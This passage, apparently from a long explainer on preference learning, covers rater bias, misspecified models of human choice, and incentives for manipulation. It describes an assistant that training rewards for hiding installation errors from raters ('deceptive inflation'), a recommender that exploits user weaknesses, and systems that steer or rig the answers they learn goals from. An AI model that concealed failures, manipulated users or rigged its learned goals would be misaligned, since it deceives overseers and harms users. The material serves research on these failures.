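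The loss is small when the bias is mild. A judge who picks the second of two equally good options 60% of the time has a b of about −0.4, which lowers the estimate of β for close calls by about 4%. The software can correct for the bias by recording which option came first and estimating b along with the rewards.

### Answers that the form leaves out

Many forms require an answer even from a rater who has none. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer "don't know". Some think the option makes it easy to avoid thinking, while others argue that forcing an opinion from someone who has none produces bad data. Eckman and colleagues report that when the 2022 experiment offered the option to half of the raters, fewer than 3% of them chose it and the overall distribution of labels did not change. Adding it did little harm but did not measurably improve the labels.

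In another project that Eckman and colleagues describe, raters could mark their labels as uncertain. They did so more often for some genres of text, and the model also performed poorly on those genres. Developers could use such marks to decide where they need more data or clearer instructions.

A missing "neither" option causes a different problem in comparisons. Suppose the dinner app asks a cook whose child has a nut allergy to choose between peanut satay and almond cake. The cook picks the cake because it would be easier to keep away from the child, and the app raises its estimate for almond cake. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so no number of such answers could show that both dishes are unacceptable. A single press of a "neither" button would show this, if the system treated the answer as evidence against both dishes. Dropping the pair, as Christiano and colleagues did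 when raters could not compare two clips, would lose that information.

### Tone and length of the outputs

Randomising the position of answers in a query prevents a reward model from learning position as a sign of quality. Tone can't be randomised in the same way because it is part of the answer. If raters favour confident answers, confidence will correlate with high scores throughout the training data, and the reward model can learn to reward it.

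*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's style affects how people judge it. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, authoritatively, in simple language or in complex language, and collected 1,500 outputs. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true number of errors.

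Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but crowdworkers reported more in the cautious answers. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), though this alone does not show that tone caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident.

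The evidence of an effect on trained models is weaker. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality ratings. The models also differed in other ways, so the researchers call the finding preliminary.

Length may have a similar influence. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and others in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed this partly to the wordy style of ChatGPT's answers, but that comparison did not isolate the effect of length.

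To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues paired ordinary answers with answers to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention, but tone still influenced their ratings. Asking about one kind of error at a time did not solve the problem either, because raters marked the mismatched answers as less factual even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suggest using trained raters or carefully combining several raters' judgements, but they did not measure whether either would help. A statistical correction can include length as a separate term, as the model in *OSCAR* does, so that the effect of length is not counted as quality.

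### Questions that a model writes

When a language model asks its own questions, it also chooses how to word and present them. It could ask a cook "Shall I make the curry hotter, as usual?", fill in an answer for her to confirm, or offer three options from the hundreds available. Each choice makes some answers easier to give than others, even if the model gains nothing from those answers.

The effect of a suggested answer is the easiest to test. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a value "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. People caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules in the instructions. The experiment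 had no group without suggestions, so it does not show how many errors people missed because of the suggestions.

It does show that participants rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting took more work. Half of them had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer correct ones, so accuracy hardly changed, at 68% with the requirement and 66% without it. A bonus for the most accurate raters had no clear effect. People with favourable attitudes towards AI, measured in a survey a week earlier, accepted more of the wrong values.

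A system that learns preferences should make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy. It can also hold back its own suggestion until the person has answered, but then the suggestion no longer saves time. Raters' speed may not show who accepts suggestions carelessly. In this experiment, time on the task had almost no direct correlation with accuracy, although slower raters did somewhat better once the researchers controlled for other factors.

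Survey research suggests similar effects. Eckman and colleagues report that people tend to say "yes" to yes/no questions, and that when a survey reminds them of an earlier answer, they tend to confirm it instead of updating it. Examples can remind people of things they would have left out, but when a question lists only common examples, people tend to omit uncommon ones. If a dinner app asks "Is there anything you avoid, such as pork or shellfish?", users might therefore be less likely to mention nuts than if the question also listed allergies.

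An app can detect a leading question with a split sample, giving opposite wordings to random halves of its users. Suppose half the users want hotter food, half want milder, and one in five people who would honestly answer "no" say "yes" anyway. Then 60% say yes to "Would you like it hotter?" and 60% say yes to "Would you like it milder?", a total of 120%, when unbiased answers would add up to 100%. Averaging the 60% who say yes to hotter food with the 40% who say no to milder food gives the correct figure of 50%, but only if both wordings encourage agreement equally. For a single cook, the app would have to alternate the wordings over time.

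Pretesting can find other problems before the real answers are collected. Survey designers may spend weeks or months testing questions on small groups to make sure people understand them the same way. Eckman (2025) advises developers who collect labels to test both the instructions and the form, and to write instructions at an eighth-grade reading level. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter also recommend pretesting, but they give no measurement of how much it improves labels, and in 2024 they knew of no research on whether simpler wording helps. If a model writes a new question for every user, its developers can't test each one in advance, but they could test a sample or restrict the model to templates they have already tested.

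### Pointing the rater to particular features

Framing can also help raters give better answers. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. The robot starts with demonstrations that neglected one feature of the task, such as how close the mug comes to a person. It sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they neglected and those that don't matter. Its "informed" starting estimate keeps what it learned about the first group, discards what it inferred about the second and gives the third almost no weight. A selection rule based on information gain then concentrates its questions on the neglected features.

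The robot can also tell the person about its uncertainty. Before the questions, it says that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the person, for example, and asks the rater to focus on that. Its response model changes accordingly:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βᵢwᵢdᵢ))

For each feature i, wᵢ is how much the person cares about it, dᵢ is how much the two movements differ on it, and βᵢ is how much attention the rater pays to it. Every feature has the same β unless the robot gives an explanation, in which case it sets β to zero for the features it did not name, treating them as completely ignored by the rater.

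Twelve people each tried all four combinations of ordinary or informed starting estimate, with and without the explanation, doing two tasks of ten comparisons in each. The researchers then used the true reward function to score the movements that the robot rated highest. The informed estimate and the explanation each improved this score, and the two together improved it most. Each accounted for most of the variation in scores not due to the other factors (partial η² of 0.92 and 0.87).

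Measured in standard deviations of the participants' individual gains, the average gain over the ordinary estimate with no explanation was 1.55 with the explanation alone, 1.36 with the informed estimate alone and 5.84 with both. These figures are large partly because participants responded consistently. Everyone had the same four objectives and watched the same kind of example movements, and every task began from the same simulated demonstrations. The experiment therefore measured how well the robot recovered a goal the researchers supplied, not how well it learned the participants' own preferences.

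People also found the comparisons easier with the explanation, and their perceived workload fell from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But their rankings of the four versions did not differ reliably. One participant found it helpful to know which feature to focus on, while another preferred to balance the features without guidance.

The explanation helped less in simulations than it did with real people, perhaps because the simulated rater could weigh every feature without effort and so had less need of advice on where to look. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, answers that considered only that feature helped for the first few questions, but performance then declined because the robot learned nothing about how to balance it against the others. With the ordinary starting estimate, the robot eventually performed worse with the explanation than without it in all four settings.

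The same explanation could mislead the robot if it named the wrong feature. Merker and colleagues also ran a robot that carries a knife through a kitchen past a stove and a cat. Suppose path A scores 1 point higher than path B for distance from the stove but 2 points lower for distance from the cat, and every β is 1. A rater who considers both features chooses A 27% of the time. If the robot asks the same rater to focus on the stove, and the rater does, they choose A 73% of the time. The robot treats each answer as evidence about the stove alone, so its estimate of how much the cat matters does not change. If the demonstrations had neglected the cat, that estimate could remain wrong no matter how many questions the robot asked.

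In the simulations, the robot had to work out for itself which features the demonstrations had neglected. It sometimes wrongly identified a feature as neglected, discarded a good estimate as a result, and then needed extra answers to recover. The participants never encountered this error because the researchers always gave the robot the correct list of neglected features.

Mistakes about relevance could be worse. The method asks a language model ten times whether each feature matters for the task, and pulls that feature's weight towards zero if most of the answers are "no". If the language model wrongly judged the cat irrelevant, the robot would ask few questions about the cat and never mention it in its explanations. The robot could make this error without any incentive to do so, but a system that benefited from certain answers could use the same kind of explanation to get them.

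The robot could also use a split sample here, showing some pairs to one group of raters with the explanation and to another without it. If the explanation reversed the most common answer, as it does with the knife, a feature the robot had not named must matter to the raters.

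## How answers are misread

A system can draw a false conclusion from a sincere answer, even with no incentive to do so, if its response model is wrong about how the person arrived at that answer. More answers can then make the system more confident in the same mistake. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs and from simulated people in small artificial tasks.

### Misjudging how people choose

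A wrong value of the rationality constant β does little damage if the dinner app learns only from comparisons and has plenty of them, because the error rescales the reward estimates without changing the order of the dishes. A wrong value matters more when the app combines answers that differ in reliability. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that researchers often choose one value by rule of thumb and use it for every type of feedback.

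Suppose the cook chooses curry over chicken on a quiet Sunday, when her β is 2, and then chooses chicken on three busy weekday evenings, when her β is 0.2. The app starts by assigning equal probability to two hypotheses, that curry is better by 1 point and that chicken is. If it uses a β of 1 for every answer, it ends up assigning an 88% probability to her preferring chicken. With the correct values, it would assign an 80% probability to her preferring curry.

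The shape of the formula can also be wrong, because people make mistakes even on easy choices. Suppose a household finds satay 10 points worse than the roast, and one tap in 20 is random. It chooses the roast 97.5% of the time, not the 99.995% that the formula predicts. An app that ignores random taps would infer a gap of only 3.7 points, and it would infer the same gap if the true one were 200 points because someone has a nut allergy. An app that allows for random taps won't settle on 3.7, but it still can't recover the true gap, because all gaps above about 10 points produce practically the same answers.

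Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the model of a person affect the reward inferred from that person's behavior. They constructed small biases, chosen to do as much damage as possible, that made the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. They also identified assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so better models of people should lead to more accurate rewards. They tested the theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

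*Human irrationality* (2021) compares two learners in simulations. One knew what kind of irrationality each simulated person had. The other always assumed Boltzmann rationality with β set to 10. Boltzmann rationality extends the Bradley–Terry rule to any number of options. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the kind of irrationality affected it.

In one of its examples, a short-sighted person on a grid looks at most four steps ahead. A small reward is nearby and a larger one is further off, so the person walks to the small one, the only one in view. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be worth much more than the near one, since a far-sighted person would otherwise have gone for it.

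### Options the rater never considered

A person's choice is evidence of what they prefer only among the options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The store sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts in it. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

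The general form of the Boltzmann rule shows where the mistake enters:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, r is the reward, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the *choice set*, the options the person could have chosen. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: either the shopper cares about peanuts, so the dull pack is worth 3 points and the flashy one 1, or the shopper cares about packaging, and the values are reversed. With β = 1 and both packs in the choice set, buying the flashy pack raises the probability of the packaging hypothesis from 50% to 88%. With only the flashy pack in the set, the shopper would buy it under either hypothesis, so the probability should stay at 50%.

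Freedman and colleagues tested different kinds of mismatch on four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava, running 24 trials for each kind. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from their own choice set, and a simulated robot inferred the rewards while assuming a different set. The table shows the average true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the right choice set. The "best option" is the best one in either set, and a negative loss means the mistake helped.

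| Options the robot assumes | Could the person choose the best option? | Average loss | Effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than the person had | Yes | 0.04 | Too sure |
| More than the person had | Yes | −0.04 | Too unsure |
| Some missing and some extra | Yes | −0.001 | Too sure |
| More than the person had | No | 0.23 | Too unsure |
| Some missing and some extra | No | 2.06 | No clear tendency |

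The median loss was zero in every row, so the robot's mistake often made no difference to its plan. The average in the last row reflects a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. These occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes they chose from. In one example, the person had to choose between two bad paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter paths with less lava were also available, so it inferred that the person wanted long paths through lava, the opposite of the truth.

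Swapping the person's set with the robot's turns the mismatch in the first row into the one in the second. The person makes the same choice in both cases, so the robot gains in one what it loses in the other. Freedman and colleagues proved that the average loss is zero if both versions are equally likely.

They suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set, because this makes the reversals in the last row less likely. It would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot assumed more options than the shopper had and the best one was among those the shopper never saw, as in the fourth row. The same problem appears in their test of a realistic bias, in which the simulated person considered only paths that ended at a square marked "goal". The best path avoided the lava and never reached that square. The robot wrongly assumed that the person had rejected this path, and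 lost 0.67 points.

The form of a query affects how easily this mistake arises. A comparison lists its options, so the choice set is clear unless the rater overlooks one, whereas an open question leaves the choice set unstated. A cook who replies "pasta, I suppose" when the app asks about Friday may have thought of only three dishes out of 100, so the app should not conclude that she ranks pasta above the 97 she didn't consider. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person, and should fall back on safe behaviour if the person does something outside that set. They studied only demonstrations, with mostly random choice sets, so their figures do not show how large the losses would be with real raters.

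### Raters who see only part of what happened

People often judge a system's work without seeing all of it. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand trained on feedback from people who watched flat images of its movements. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to raters who could not judge depth.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what ordinary RLHF learns in this situation. The rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The rater then compares two observations by the reward to expect from each:

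P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (E[G | o] − E[G | o′])))

G is the true total reward of what happened, and E[G | o] is its average under the rater's belief after seeing the observation o. The learning system is designed as if the rater saw everything, so it treats E[G | o] as G and learns how good the behaviour looks to the rater.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer. Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, a failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and a failure whose error message the assistant has suppressed is worth −6, because the user will find it harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0. If half of all attempts fail, installing is worth 1 point on average when the assistant leaves errors visible and 0 when it suppresses them. But the rater sees only the log, which is blank both after a suppressed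 failure and when the assistant never tried. If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a blank log conceals a failure, a blank log looks worth −0.6 points. Suppressing errors then appears to be worth 2.7 points on average, so training favours it. Leaving errors visible would look better only if the rater put the chance of a concealed failure above two-thirds.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the rater overestimates the behaviour more than the best policy's behaviour and also judges it to be better. When they trained a policy on their own version of this example with a simulated rater, it switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging exactly where they had calculated it would. The definition does not require the assistant to intend anything, since training reinforces whatever gets good judgements.

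A suspicious rater can lead training to favour worse behaviour. Suppose the assistant can install a package quietly, which is worth 6 points, or print pages of tedious output while installing it, which is worth 3. If the rater thinks there is only a 20% chance that silence means success, the quiet installation looks worth 1.2 points, so training favours the tedious one. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real value to avoid seeming worse than it is. They proved that, if the same events always look the same to the rater, any policy that looks best without being best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a truly best policy that does not look best. The result applies to DPO as well as RLHF.

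An obvious correction is to replace the faulty assumption with a model of what the rater saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best policy in any of the four. The corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck.

Even with a perfect model of the rater, a system may be unable to infer the reward, because people's judgements cannot separate outcomes that look identical. In the software example, a working installation looks the same whether or not the assistant used the command that suppresses errors. Suppose the rater thinks both equally likely and values what they see at 6 points. The system can infer that the two outcomes average 6, but values of 6 and 6 fit just as well as 2 and 10. If it settles on 10 for a working installation with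 errors suppressed, it will keep suppressing them. Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom *ambiguity* and proved that, without it, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the reward. But beliefs differ between raters, and nobody holds a belief about every detail of a computer, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that matter to them.

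Developers can also show some raters the full record. Suppose raters score a suppressed failure −0.6 if they see only the log and −6 if they see everything, while an honest failure scores −4. If developers simply averaged the scores, they would have to show the full record for more than 63% of suppressed failures before suppressing an error scored worse than failing honestly. It would take less work to use a few full checks to estimate how often a blank log hides a failure, and to correct the raters' judgements accordingly.

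Raters can make mistakes even when they can see everything. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Saunders and others in which people assessed a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors. The learning system receives the same feedback whether the rater overlooked an error or the log concealed it.

### Raters who disagree, and raters who stay silent

The Bradley–Terry formula treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single set of values. When the answers come from many people, some of the inconsistency is disagreement. Suppose 100 households each compare satay with the roast once. Ninety prefer satay by 3 points, and ten have a nut allergy that makes it 200 points worse than the roast. If they all answer correctly, 90% of the answers favour satay, and fitting the formula with one score per dish puts satay about 2.2 points ahead. Serving satay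 to everyone would be worse than serving the roast by an average of 17.3 points per household.

A single round of answers can't show whether households have different tastes or make random mistakes. A hundred households that all preferred satay, and each made a mistake one time in ten, would produce the same 90%. Asking each household twice would separate the two cases. If their tastes differ, every household repeats its earlier answer, but if they share the same taste and make random mistakes, only about 82% do. This requires the system to record who gave which answer. Lang and colleagues mention work by Siththaranjan and others on what RLHF learns without such information, and they avoid the issue by assuming a single rater with fixed values. They justify this assumption with the case in which every rater follows the same written policy.

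One remedy is to estimate a distribution for each option instead of a single score, so that satay would have a 90% chance of being worth 3 points more than the roast and a 10% chance of being worth 200 less. The system could then avoid any dish that is disastrous for a tenth of households, but somebody still has to decide how much weight the minority gets. Comparisons alone also wouldn't show that the loss is 200 points, because a household with an allergy and one that merely dislikes peanuts both choose the roast.

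If tastes differ between groups, a single score depends on how many people from each group the developers hired as labellers. Casper and colleagues report that about half of the people who labelled data for OpenAI were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and about half were aged 25 to 34.

When a rater marks two options as equal, training usually counts the answer as half a vote for each, which pulls their estimated rewards together. This is right if the rater finds them equally good, but a rater may also press "equal" because both are unacceptable or because the difference takes too long to find. Asking "Are they equally good, equally bad, or hard to compare?" takes one more tap and separates these cases.

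Silence is harder to interpret because it has even more causes. Suppose 100 people try a suggested recipe, and 30 press thumbs up, 10 press thumbs down and 60 press nothing. Counting only the responses gives an approval rate of 75%. If two-thirds of the silent users disliked the dish and the rest liked it, the true rate is 50%. Counting each silent user as half a vote gives 60%. The developers can find out which figure is right only by asking a random sample of the silent users and persuading most of them to reply.

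Behaviour that seems to show interest can mislead a system in the same way. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) discusses an experiment that compared clicks on links with people's ratings. Some people clicked a lot because they could not find what they were looking for, so a system that treated clicks as approval would have made the service worse for them.

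### Cake or death

Stuart Armstrong, who led the work on riggable learning, devised an extreme example of misreading. An AI system does not know whether people value cake or death. They answer "cake" when it asks a dull question and "death" when it phrases the question seductively enough. A learner that assumes people are rational can't explain both answers with a fixed preference for either one. It can instead infer that people value death in worlds where the system has asked the seductive question and cake in worlds where it has asked the dull one. That theory fits every past answer and correctly predicts every future one.

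The problem remains even if the learner assumes that people can't value the system's own questions. A spoken question is also vibrations in the air, so the learner can still infer that people prefer death when those vibrations are present.

A simpler version shows how fast the mistake can grow. Suppose a loaded question gets the answer "death" 80% of the time, whatever the person wants. One learner treats every answer as 80% reliable, another knows the question is loaded, and a third gives each of these a 50% chance of being true. All three start with equal probability on cake and death. The table shows the probability each learner assigns to the person wanting death as the answers come in.

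| "Death" answers so far | Treats answers as 80% reliable | Knows the question is loaded | Unsure whether it is loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 50% | 65% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 50% | 66% |

The first learner multiplies the odds that the person wants death by four with each answer, since it assumes that someone who wants death is four times as likely to give that answer. Three answers bring the odds to 64 to 1. The learner that knows the question is loaded doesn't change its estimate, because people give the same answers whether they want cake or death. The unsure learner never puts the probability that the person wants death above two-thirds, since a person who wants cake and faces a loaded question remains as good an explanation as each one in which the person wants death.

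Now suppose each learner treats dull questions as 80% reliable, asks one three times and hears "cake" every time. The first learner's evidence cancels out, and its confidence returns to 50%. The learner that knew about the loading becomes 98.5% sure that the person wants cake, and the unsure learner becomes 97% sure. Asking in more than one way helps a lot, provided the learner already has some reason to trust the dull question. If it thought the dull wording was just as likely to draw "cake" from everyone, it could not tell which wording was misleading.

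The essay *Cake, or death!* describes an older puzzle of the same name, in which a system misjudges the value of an answer before hearing it. The system can make one cake or three deaths, and it scores one point for each thing it makes that the programmer wants. It gives cake and death each a 50% chance of being what the programmer wants, and it can ask first without losing points. If it doesn't ask, it makes three deaths, for an expected 1.5 points. If it asks, it makes the right thing, which is worth 1 point after "cake" and 3 after "death", for an average of 2. But a badly designed system still uses its present 50% doubt to value what it will make after hearing the answer, so it counts these outcomes as 0.5 and 1.5. Their average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it expects without asking, so it doesn't ask.

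### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal values

Human behavior alone does not show whether people tend to choose what they like or what they dislike. In the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying both the rationality parameter β and every reward by −1 leaves all the predictions unchanged. For example, a cook who usually chooses curry could love curry and tend to choose what she likes, or hate curry and tend to choose what she hates. Engineers sensibly rule out the second interpretation by assuming that β is positive, but they do not learn this from the data.

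Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns what the person wants into what the person does, with all its biases. The resulting behaviour is p(R). They assume that the learner already knows how the person would act in every situation, so no further observation can help. For any reward function at all, there is some planner that produces exactly this behaviour. Four pairs fit equally well:

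- The person has ordinary human values and pursues them with ordinary human biases.
- The person has the opposite values and always works against them in the same biased way.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply lists the behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds perfectly.

A system can do great harm if it infers the wrong combination of a reward function and a model of how the person acts on it. The person's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, and for any policy the system follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much reward as the worst possible mistake would.

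Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this does not help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. They proved, for any reasonable programming language, that the last two pairs in the list are hardly longer than the behaviour itself, so they are close to the simplest explanations possible. They argued informally that the ordinary human explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and which choices count as mistakes. People disagree about those judgements, and the same person may change their mind when the question is worded differently. Counting running time as well as program length does not change the result.

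Critics dispute the second step. The ordinary explanation may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate people's behaviour, because that behaviour may really come from goals and biased planning. They also object that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. A theory with empty starting conditions and a single law listing every event could explain the history of the universe, yet most physicists trust simplicity to reject it. Defenders reply that predicting behaviour doesn't require dividing it into values and mistakes, so there is no reason to expect the shortest program to contain the division people would recognise.

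Part of the result is not in dispute. A person's values and their exact opposite, each with a matching planner, are about equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them. The weak assumption that people choose what they want more often than not is enough to rule out the opposite values. But it doesn't solve the problem of the loaded question, because people who usually choose well can still answer badly when someone asks them in a particular way. Ordinary assumptions may therefore be enough for most questions, but not for those whose wording overrides the person's judgement.

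Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what counts as a reasonable value or a mistake that nobody can derive from observation alone. People apply them to one another constantly. For example, Gorman and Armstrong note that we assume someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and isn't enjoying it. Another example is that moral values should outweigh tastes when they conflict. Listing every such assumption by hand would be impractical, so they compare the task to learning from data in which people have labelled only a few examples. A developer could test the loaded wording on people who have ordered cake every week for a year. If 80% of them still answered "death", the developer could blame the wording, but only by assuming that a year of orders is better evidence of their preferences than one answer.

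Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. She may want his money and have calculated from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. An observer could tell them apart by seeing whether Alice estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This depends on the names in the code meaning what they seem to mean when the decision-maker is a computer program, and on knowing what the brain activity represents when it is a person.

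### Better models of the rater

One way to avoid the harm from wrong assumptions about raters is to learn how they actually behave. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. It starts with a flexible model of planning that behaves like a Boltzmann-rational person, then adjusts the model to fit someone who is systematically irrational. Starting near rationality supplies a normative assumption, since the learner assumes that people pursue their goals and departs from this only as far as the data require. The method can also train on tasks whose true reward the designers already know, where any gap between the best action and the person's action must be a mistake. But people may make different mistakes on the tasks that matter, where nobody knows the reward.

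Richer answers can supply information that a better model would otherwise have to guess. The shopper could explain that they never saw the cheaper peanuts, which would correct the system's assumption about the options they had considered. The user judging a software installation could reply "I can't tell from this log", and the system could then fetch the missing record. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the policy about what it did, but that requires getting truthful answers out of a machine-learning model, which is an unsolved problem. The system also has to interpret any explanation a person gives. People do not always know why they chose as they did, and a prompt that offers a likely reason encourages them to accept it.

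A good model of human error has a further drawback, which Gorman and Armstrong illustrate with a simulated video recommender. Each day the system picks one of 1,000 videos for a user and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Every video has five features that appeal to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes it is

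P(finishes) = exp(−a² − b²)

where a measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and b how far it is from their weaknesses. The user's benefit depends only on a. It is 10 − 100a², so a video that misses their preferences by too much is worse than whatever they would otherwise have been doing.

Across 150 simulated users, a recommender that knew each user's preferences and weaknesses got them to finish 77% of its videos, but watching the videos left them worse off by about 2.4 points on average. A recommender that chose the video each user would like best got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off by about 3 points. Anyone who took a finished video as a sign of approval would therefore have preferred the harmful recommender.

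The system that started with information only about users' weaknesses exploited them as far as it could, then became less harmful as it learned users' preferences. The one that started with information about their preferences did the least harm at first, then became more harmful as it learned their weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and infer their values from behaviour. Their numbers depend on a formula they made up, but the ordering follows from an objective that rewards finished videos whether or not the user enjoyed them, so information about human error helps the system get people to finish videos.

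## When the system benefits from a particular answer

Most of the systems in the previous section misread people without gaining anything from the mistake. A system can gain from a particular answer when it learns its goal from people's answers while already earning a score on that goal, because an answer then affects both what the system aims for and how high it can score. If the dinner app plans curries better than roasts, it scores higher when the cook says "curry", whatever she would really like to eat.

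A system that benefits from a particular answer may have an incentive to steer people toward it. The evidence for this consists of arguments, proofs and one small simulated world, and it concerns what an objective rewards rather than what training teaches real systems to do.

### Instructions inside the formula

The AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that a system that carries out people's instructions will predict more success in futures where its users give it easier instructions. Unless its designers prevent it, the system therefore has a reason to influence its users, just as it does to influence anything else that affects its results.

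The mistake lies in the formula that the system maximises, as Yudkowsky explained in *User maximization* (2016). Suppose the dinner app maximises the probability that the cook gets the dish she asked for. Omelettes succeed 99% of the time and soufflés 60%. If the app says nothing, she asks for each half the time, and the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 79.5%. If the app first remarks that soufflés often collapse, she asks for an omelette 90% of the time, and the probability rises to 95.1%. The formula favours the remark because the app can change her request, even though the remark makes the app no better at helping her cook.

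Yudkowsky argues that the request should be a constant outside the formula. The app would take each request as given and look for the best way to fulfil it, with no credit for receiving an easy one. This is harder when the system has to talk to the user to find out what the request is. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists choosing what to ask users without manipulating them as an open problem for systems that follow orders. It mentions a similar problem with explanations, where scoring a system on how well it explains its plans to people makes those people part of what it optimises.

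### The child who picks which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues studied the problem mathematically, using the example of a child who does not know whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, whose answer determines the goal. Becoming a banker is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. The child's only action is choosing which parent to ask.

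In the general version, a system acts for a fixed number of steps, and everything it does and observes forms a *history*, h. A reward function R gives each complete history a score, R(h). A *learning process*, ρ, is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the possible reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The system follows the policy π with the highest value:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h, ρ) R(h)

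The outer sum runs over histories and the inner sum over reward functions. The policy affects which history occurs, and the history supplies both the behaviour to score and the reward function used to score it. A system can therefore raise V either by pursuing a goal more effectively or by acting so that the learning process settles on a goal that gives higher scores.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the *environment*, μ, which is a full description of how the world would respond to the system, including what each parent would say. Formally, there must be some fixed set of probabilities P(R | μ) such that, for every history,

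P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over environments. The system's actions can help it discover which environment it is in, but they cannot change which goal is right there.

A learning process ρ is unriggable if no policy can shift the reward function that the system expects to end up with, and riggable otherwise. Formally, let e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) R be the probability-weighted average of the reward functions after history h. The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same under every policy, both at the start and from any later point.

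The child's learning process can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes the parents will say.

| The child's belief about the parents | Kind of learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if the parents disagree, but not in a predictable direction |
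| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career, and the child knows how |

In the last case, the child learns nothing by asking. Its choice of which parent to ask determines its career, and it asks the mother because her answer leads to a reward of 10, while the father's leads to 1.

In the middle case, asking either parent gives an even chance of each career, so the child expects 5.5 whatever it does. The process is still influenceable, because no fact about the world can fix the right career when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain that banking is right, without knowing whether the father would disagree, so banking would have to be right even in the world where he does. By the same reasoning, medicine would have to be right in that world, because a child who asks the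 father hears "doctor" and becomes certain of that instead. Only one of the two careers can be right.

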